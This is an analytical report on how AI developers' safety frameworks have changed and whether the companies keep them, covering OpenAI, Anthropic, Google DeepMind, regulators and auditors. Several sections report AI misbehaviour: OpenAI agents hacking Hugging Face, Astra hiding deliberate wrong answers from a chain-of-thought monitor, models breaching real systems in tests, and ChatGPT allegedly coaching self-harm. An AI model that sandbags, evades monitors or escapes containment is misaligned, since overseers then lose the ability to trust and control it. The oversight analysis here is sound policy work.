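Version 3.2 strengthened the checks on management. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This was a real improvement because the policy otherwise requires an outside review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. The board and the Trust must also approve any report in which Anthropic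 justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with its competitors. Anthropic otherwise leaves that decision to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Anthropic used to require that every employee with regular clearance receive the complete Risk Report. In version 3.4, it reduced this to at least 200 employees because it wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew. The other employees with regular clearance still receive a version with few omissions, and 200 readers are enough for somebody to notice a misleading claim, so the change probably weakens the safeguard only slightly, if at all. Version 3.4 also requires the company to disclose every omission from the public report.

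The most important change in version 3.4 concerns how Anthropic defines the threshold for models that can automate research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the usual rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, usually grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

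But progress might have slowed down without AI. Suppose it would have fallen to a threefold increase a year, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate, fitting two years of threefold growth into one (3 × 3 = 9), yet the total would look normal. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and in this example progress might just continue at its old pace. That reasoning makes sense for detecting acceleration, but the same threshold also determines when Anthropic must have its reports reviewed and when its promises about competitors apply, so a narrower definition can delay those protections. The earlier wording did not settle whether such a case counted, so it is impossible to say exactly how much the requirement shrank.

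### What companies promise if their competitors are careless

A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. OpenAI added one in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

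Anthropic's policy contains promises that apply only if competitors are far behind or behave responsibly, and only to models that cross the threshold for automating research.

| Situation | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Its normal requirements apply | Delays the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
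| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Its normal requirements apply | Matches or exceeds their safeguards, and delays the model if necessary |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its safeguards, subject to conditions | Makes no promise to delay, but would "strongly consider" a pause |

OpenAI's clause preserves more of the original requirement, because the safeguards stay in place until the company acts to lower them. It must also announce the change, which gives outsiders a chance to object. Anthropic's promises apply only if it has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that all its close competitors are careful. AI companies keep much of their safety and development work secret, so this evidence may rarely exist, and Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is unsure.

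A company can give up most of its safeguards and still meet the condition about remaining "more protective" if its competitor has almost none. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but the clause applies when a dangerous system is already available, so a company can argue that one more adds little. If several companies reason this way, each can weaken its safeguards toward the level of the weakest competitor without becoming the weakest itself. The total risk may then rise considerably, even though every company has concluded that its own contribution is small.

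AI companies sometimes have good reason to consider competitors when they revise their safety rules. If anyone can already download a model that answers a dangerous question, a filter on a different model may inconvenience honest users without stopping any attackers. Lowering that safeguard is justified if it no longer protects anybody. The same reasoning does not apply to harms that each company can cause separately. For example, a competitor's poorly controlled AI agents do not make OpenAI's or Anthropic's any safer.

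Google DeepMind made its safety commitments depend on other companies before Anthropic did. It published its first framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it weakened its obligation to act by presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI, it did not attach a list of conditions. In September 2025, it extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour in dangerous ways. It was the only company in the study of twelve frameworks to cover all four main risk areas the researchers looked for.

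### What OpenAI left out, and what it has yet to write down

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on manipulation. Its first framework, of December 2023, included persuasion as a risk, which was most serious if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks only three areas of capability and omits persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society will have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this excuses OpenAI.

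A company can reasonably decide that a danger belongs in another policy. That policy is an equal substitute only if it requires tests and safeguards before release, as the framework did. OpenAI (2026) included manipulation again in a separate framework written to meet new laws, but still assessed GPT-6 Astra under the older one.

According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the April 2025 revision also dropped a general testing requirement, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention it. The first framework required OpenAI to test versions of its models that it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. These tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do with a stolen model. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, such as better ways to find a model's full ability without retraining it, but people who relied on the list would not have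 known to ask. Anthropic has done better on this point by recording the exclusion of insiders, even though that change was only to a footnote.

Parts of the revision were improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentary that found the role of autonomy unclear, praised the framework's more sensible structure and greater attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how certain the company had to be that a safeguard worked. A team could therefore build every listed safeguard without knowing whether they were good enough.

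In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its safety rules, prompted by the Hugging Face hack and by signs that Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattack ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development as its framework required, so the old rules had some effect. But Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

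The planned changes would strengthen the requirements. OpenAI wants the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. It already requires automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

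It is not entirely clear who will do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The safety publications it listed between October 7 and November 9 did not include a new Preparedness Framework.

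OpenAI's announced safeguards are therefore currently stronger than its framework. This is better than the reverse, but it leaves the safeguards easy to remove. A manager who needs computing power for a late product could reduce the new monitoring without changing the framework. If the framework required the monitoring, the company would at least have to revise a public document first, and an accurate change log would let outsiders see what it had removed.

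## Do AI companies carry out the safety commitments they have made?

Anyone can find a weakened promise by comparing two versions of a policy. A promise that a company leaves in the text but does not carry out is harder to find, because the evidence is usually inside the company. Most studies therefore rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, watermarking and protecting model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

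In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, were whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it.

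The average score was 53 percent, although Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the abstract on the publisher's website. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, or 8 of 48 possible points across three indicators and 16 companies. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the 8 points between them, only about half of the 15 available to those five.

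The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find enough evidence in a company's own publications, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without saying so. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have a good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, and some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own. The study measures only disclosed conduct, so actual security could be much better than the 17 percent figure indicates.

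The scores can also be too generous. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, and because it is scored yes or no, a small project counts as much as a large programme. The company may also have been doing the research before it made any commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Without that information, even OpenAI's score of 83 percent does not show that the commitments changed its behaviour.

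### Who published a framework after Seoul?

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. This promise is much easier to check than their other commitments.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and the coding startup Magic had published frameworks by the end of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February, in time for the summit. In March, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, including Nvidia and xAI. The other eight signatories had no policy that METR counted.

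xAI met the deadline only in a formal sense. On the day the summit opened, it published a draft that applied to future models it had not yet begun to develop, so the draft placed no limits on the Grok models people were already using. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. A week after the full version appeared, xAI released the coding model that exceeded its new limit for dishonesty.

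In the summer of 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Z.ai, a Chinese signatory formerly called Zhipu AI. It also urged the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish "a full safety framework". Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework either, but they had not signed the Seoul commitments.

The number of published frameworks is a weak measure of safety, since Cohere met the deadline with a document that later scored 8 percent in the study of twelve frameworks. The Seoul signatories also made the more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Several have since attached more conditions to their own pledges to stop.

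### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their practices as well as their policies. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five companies answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator.

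| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Companies generally got better grades for their frameworks than for these plans. Having a framework did little by itself to raise a company's grade. xAI received a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none, received a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations they must follow.

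The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It also reports that the four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but none promised to go first. Their condition was that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

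Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition in 2025, saying that such assessments did not account for all of its safety work. This is a reasonable concern about any index based mainly on public evidence. It applies even more to the four companies that did not answer the 2026 survey, although companies that decline to answer have less reason to complain about omissions.

Companies also have grounds to object to the choice of indicators. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so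 readers cannot see how much any reviewer affected the average.

These problems make small differences between scores unreliable. On the index's scale, which runs to 4.3, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, close enough that another panel might reverse their order. Another panel would be much less likely to rank Mistral (0.33) above Anthropic (2.66).

### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

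Anthropic had to apply its framework in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. It activated the safeguards as a precaution on May 22, the day it released the model.

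Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous material. To protect the model's weights, it also limited how quickly data could leave the systems that hold them. If the weights filled one terabyte, stealing them would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. The delay gives the security team time to notice and cut off the connection.

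This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to avoid them. It could also have used the uncertainty about Opus 4 as an excuse to wait, as OpenAI later did with the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the security standard Anthropic met was easier than the one in force nine days earlier, because the company had just excluded more kinds of insiders from it.

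Outsiders can check the classifiers fairly well by trying to get around them, and Anthropic has paid people who succeed. Outsiders cannot check the limits on data transfers, because only someone with access to Anthropic's systems can see whether those limits work. They also depend on Anthropic for most of the evidence about how close Opus 4 came to the threshold.

### The order of events around Astra

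OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret because a serious security incident and a capability threshold came within weeks of each other. OpenAI says that Astra, then in development, was not involved in the July hack of Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early July | The Hugging Face incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
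| August 7 | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remains on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
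| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

The July dates come from Fortune (2026) and the later ones from OpenAI's announcements. These dates put the incident first, then the pause, then the release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The large run that OpenAI held back for longer was for future versions of Astra, so the company did not need to restart it to release the current version.

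The dates suggest that the framework does not account for the whole two-week pause. OpenAI has not said when the pause began, but if it was over by August 18, when the company described it, it began no later than August 4. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded only on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

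The incident is the more likely trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused the training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its August 18 announcement linked the slowdown to both the incident and Astra's abilities. The framework more clearly explains OpenAI's actions from August 7, when it paused Astra work that fell short of the new rules and began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools.

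OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company had adequate safeguards in its products but had not applied them to its own tests.

### What did the framework require?

OpenAI had promised in its framework that if a model had Critical cybersecurity capability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Other passages in the framework covered the safeguards and who would approve them.

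| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet its new rules, and continued work that did |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model | Tightened the isolation of test environments, encrypted saved versions of Astra and monitored its use of tools |
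| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical, which it "expected" to do | Rated Astra Critical before publishing an update |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards and company leaders make the final decision | Followed this process and published a summary of its safeguards report |

OpenAI can argue that it complied with the first row. The text required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as the possible Critical rating. On a very literal reading, the halt never applied, because OpenAI did not confirm the rating until September 1, when it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI deserves credit for acting in August, while it was still unsure.

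The framework described safeguards for the High level but set no standard for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to write one after the model had arrived. On August 18, OpenAI said that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the incident and had only started to put them in place. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met those requirements, but outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether they were strict enough. They would have had one if OpenAI had updated the framework first, as it had expected to.

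A complete halt might not have protected people better, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and to test its safeguards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. If the controls in those environments worked, continuing there added little risk, and OpenAI's approach was a justified adaptation of the requirement to halt. If the controls were inadequate, OpenAI diluted the requirement, because it kept developing a dangerous model without the protection that the halt was supposed to guarantee.

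OpenAI also improved its practice beyond what the framework spelled out. In its July report, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before giving many employees access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use, followed by an initial period of restricted access.

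The institute had also recommended a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. That voluntary notice does not oblige OpenAI to give another.

Other companies did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent behaviour that might require such a pause. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during tests. Anthropic may have fixed the problem without needing to pause, but its guardrails had not prevented every incident.

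### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI reports that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might stop some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse.

Monitoring is a weaker point. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. Other AI models do part of this work by reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and hide this from the monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol.

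OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitor, so the result does not show that Astra does this without being told to. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to hide its abilities in this way. That would weaken capability tests as well as monitoring, because a framework cannot trigger the right safeguards if a model can deliberately fail the test without being detected.

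Outside testers examined parts of the model. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into hardened software, which is the ability the Critical rating depends on. OpenAI therefore gave Astra that rating, its highest, despite the extra burden, when Irregular's results alone might have supported a lower one. This makes it harder to argue that the company will always interpret its tests in its own favour.

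The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, which is the situation that matters most for this safeguard. It did not say whether the monitoring was good enough overall.

Outsiders can confirm when OpenAI released Astra, and customers can see which abilities it restricted, but neither can tell whether every unsafe workload stopped in August or how much of OpenAI's research the pause affected. Company leaders used an internal safeguards report to decide that Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI's published summary leaves out details from that report, some of which could help attackers.

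The most detailed outside review is a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, before the pause. The analysis can therefore help outsiders understand what went wrong, but not whether OpenAI carried out the pause as it described. To check that, a reviewer would need the dates of the pause, a list of the workloads it covered and the logs showing when each one stopped and restarted.

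## Can regulators and outside auditors keep practice in line with the text?

The GDPR offers some of the best evidence on how a demanding law changes what companies do, because regulators have enforced it since May 2018 and economists have measured the response. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology companies they used, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted for advertising firms, which regulators were watching most closely.

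In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer and colleagues (2024) found a longer-lasting change inside companies. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable US companies and did 15 percent less computing. These figures measure volume, so they don't show whether a company deleted old server logs or its customers' location data.

The law also had drawbacks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimates that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Many of those apps were probably of little value, but some would have been useful. Websites also dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, which increased the relative share of Google and Facebook.

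### Why the largest cases take years

On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints accusing Google and Facebook of forcing users to consent. Google had not yet moved its European decision-making to Ireland, so the French regulator could decide the Google case alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the complaint.

Facebook's European base was in Ireland, and the GDPR makes the regulator in a company's home country lead a cross-border case. The Irish regulator proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million and largely accepted Facebook's legal argument for using personal data in advertising. Regulators elsewhere objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland. The final fines, in January 2023, were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

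A company can profit from an unlawful practice despite a large fine if the regulator takes years to impose it. Suppose the practice earns the company €100 million a year. If the regulator fines it €210 million after four years and seven months, the company still keeps about €250 million. The law firm DLA Piper counted roughly €5.9 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, but that total does not show how much companies earned before they were fined. In 2025, the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, which will apply from April 2027.

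The legal scholar Filippo Lancieri attributes the gap between data protection law and company practice to companies' information advantage and market power. Europe and the United States rely on customers, lawsuits and regulators to make companies comply. All three work badly when a company knows far more than anyone else about what it does with people's data. Market power makes the problem worse, because customers who dislike a dominant company's practices may have no alternative.

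### When do companies keep voluntary pledges?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which commitments to self-policing led to better compliance, using records of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to policing themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

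Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record had the most room to improve but were less likely to do so.

The findings about threats and surveillance are compatible, because a company that makes a pledge to escape an imminent penalty gets what it wants as soon as it signs, whereas repeated inspections give it a reason to do the work. The study was not an experiment, and regulators may inspect some facilities more for reasons that also affect compliance. It still suggests that pledges work better alongside inspection than as a replacement for it. AI companies have made many pledges, but no government inspects these companies as routinely as environmental agencies inspect factories.

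### Company frameworks become law

Recent laws are meant to make AI companies keep their promises by turning frontier safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

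| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Regulators can enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying duties |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required, with exceptions |

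The American fines are small for companies this large. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with up to 4 percent under the GDPR.

SB 53 also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington research centre CSIS, cites estimates that only three models had exceeded that threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic published a framework for the law even though none of the three models is its own.

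### Do penalties encourage vaguer promises?

If a company can be punished only for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to make those promises vague. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds and protects model weights, but it lets the company decide how strict to be.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 gives this worry some support. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the voluntary policy would reflect what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law. Anthropic's most ambitious statements may therefore be in one document and its legally enforceable promises in another.

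Other evidence suggests that the threat of fines does not lead companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy, where the fine for breaking a compliance framework probably did not apply, so fear of that fine does not explain the change well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made their commitments more conditional in early 2025, months before California passed the law. OpenAI's own compliance framework was specific enough for The Midas Project to notice that two system cards lacked the promised risk tiers.

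So far, the law seems to have encouraged companies to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones more than to make either vaguer. This separation could still mislead people who read only the more ambitious voluntary document. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum safeguards themselves, but they would then have to decide what is adequate for models they know less about than the companies do.

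### Legislators can weaken a requirement too

Legislators can weaken a safety requirement before companies have to follow it. According to CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. New York's first version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition and also removed protection for whistleblowers. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in SB 315.

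The EU's Digital Omnibus is a clearer case because it changed existing law, whereas removing a duty from a draft does not take away protection that people already had. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case these were late.

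The Commission also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. This would have made it much harder for regulators to find companies that had wrongly exempted their systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the registration duty and set fixed dates for the other duties.

| High-risk system | Date in the 2024 law | Date agreed in May 2026 | Delay |
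|---|---|---|---|
| Software for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products such as machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had a reasonable argument for a delay. The European standards bodies were late, and a company that has to comply without standards may spend money on documents that turn out to be useless. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied faced a similar choice over technical documentation. But someone who applies for a job in 2027 faces the same risk from biased software as before, and the agreement doesn't replace the missing duties with anything equivalent. The delay therefore dilutes that applicant's protection, even if the standards later improve the safeguards.

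### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can reduce the information gap Lancieri describes if companies let them see enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Anthropic later went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space.

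METR's reviews show why access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubled rate of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR disclosed about the private one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

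In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the private figures, outsiders would have had little reason to question Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic still decides how much of the evidence the public sees. It could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR did something similar in March, when it read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and discussed what the public version left out. Readers can learn when important evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning for themselves. Anthropic argues that some of the withheld information is commercially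 sensitive or could help attackers.

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank with its supervisors, however, a company can dismiss an evaluator it invited voluntarily.

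METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, so these ties have not simply made it repeat Anthropic's view. The disagreement did not obviously harm Anthropic, though, because METR still judged the risk to be low. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, since it could report that conclusion but could not stop the release.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House in which they promised internal safety teams, technical controls, outside assessment and review by their boards. The accord set no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

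| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

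The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company can write its own. The White House says the controls should help ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That addresses a real danger after the Hugging Face hack, but the wording leaves a lot to interpretation.

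The accord does not define who is qualified to audit an AI company or what would make an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Another auditor warns in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careful firms can lose business to less careful ones. Both work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, but New York's hiring audits and the market for security certificates give their concerns some support.

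Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). His point is fair for Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which scored poorly on earlier assessments and have now promised outside audits. Short and Toffel's results suggest that these promises will have more effect if the government also checks what happens after the companies hire their auditors.

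### Can states sue over safety claims?

A company that describes its product as safe may be liable if the product is dangerous, even when no AI law sets a standard for it. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

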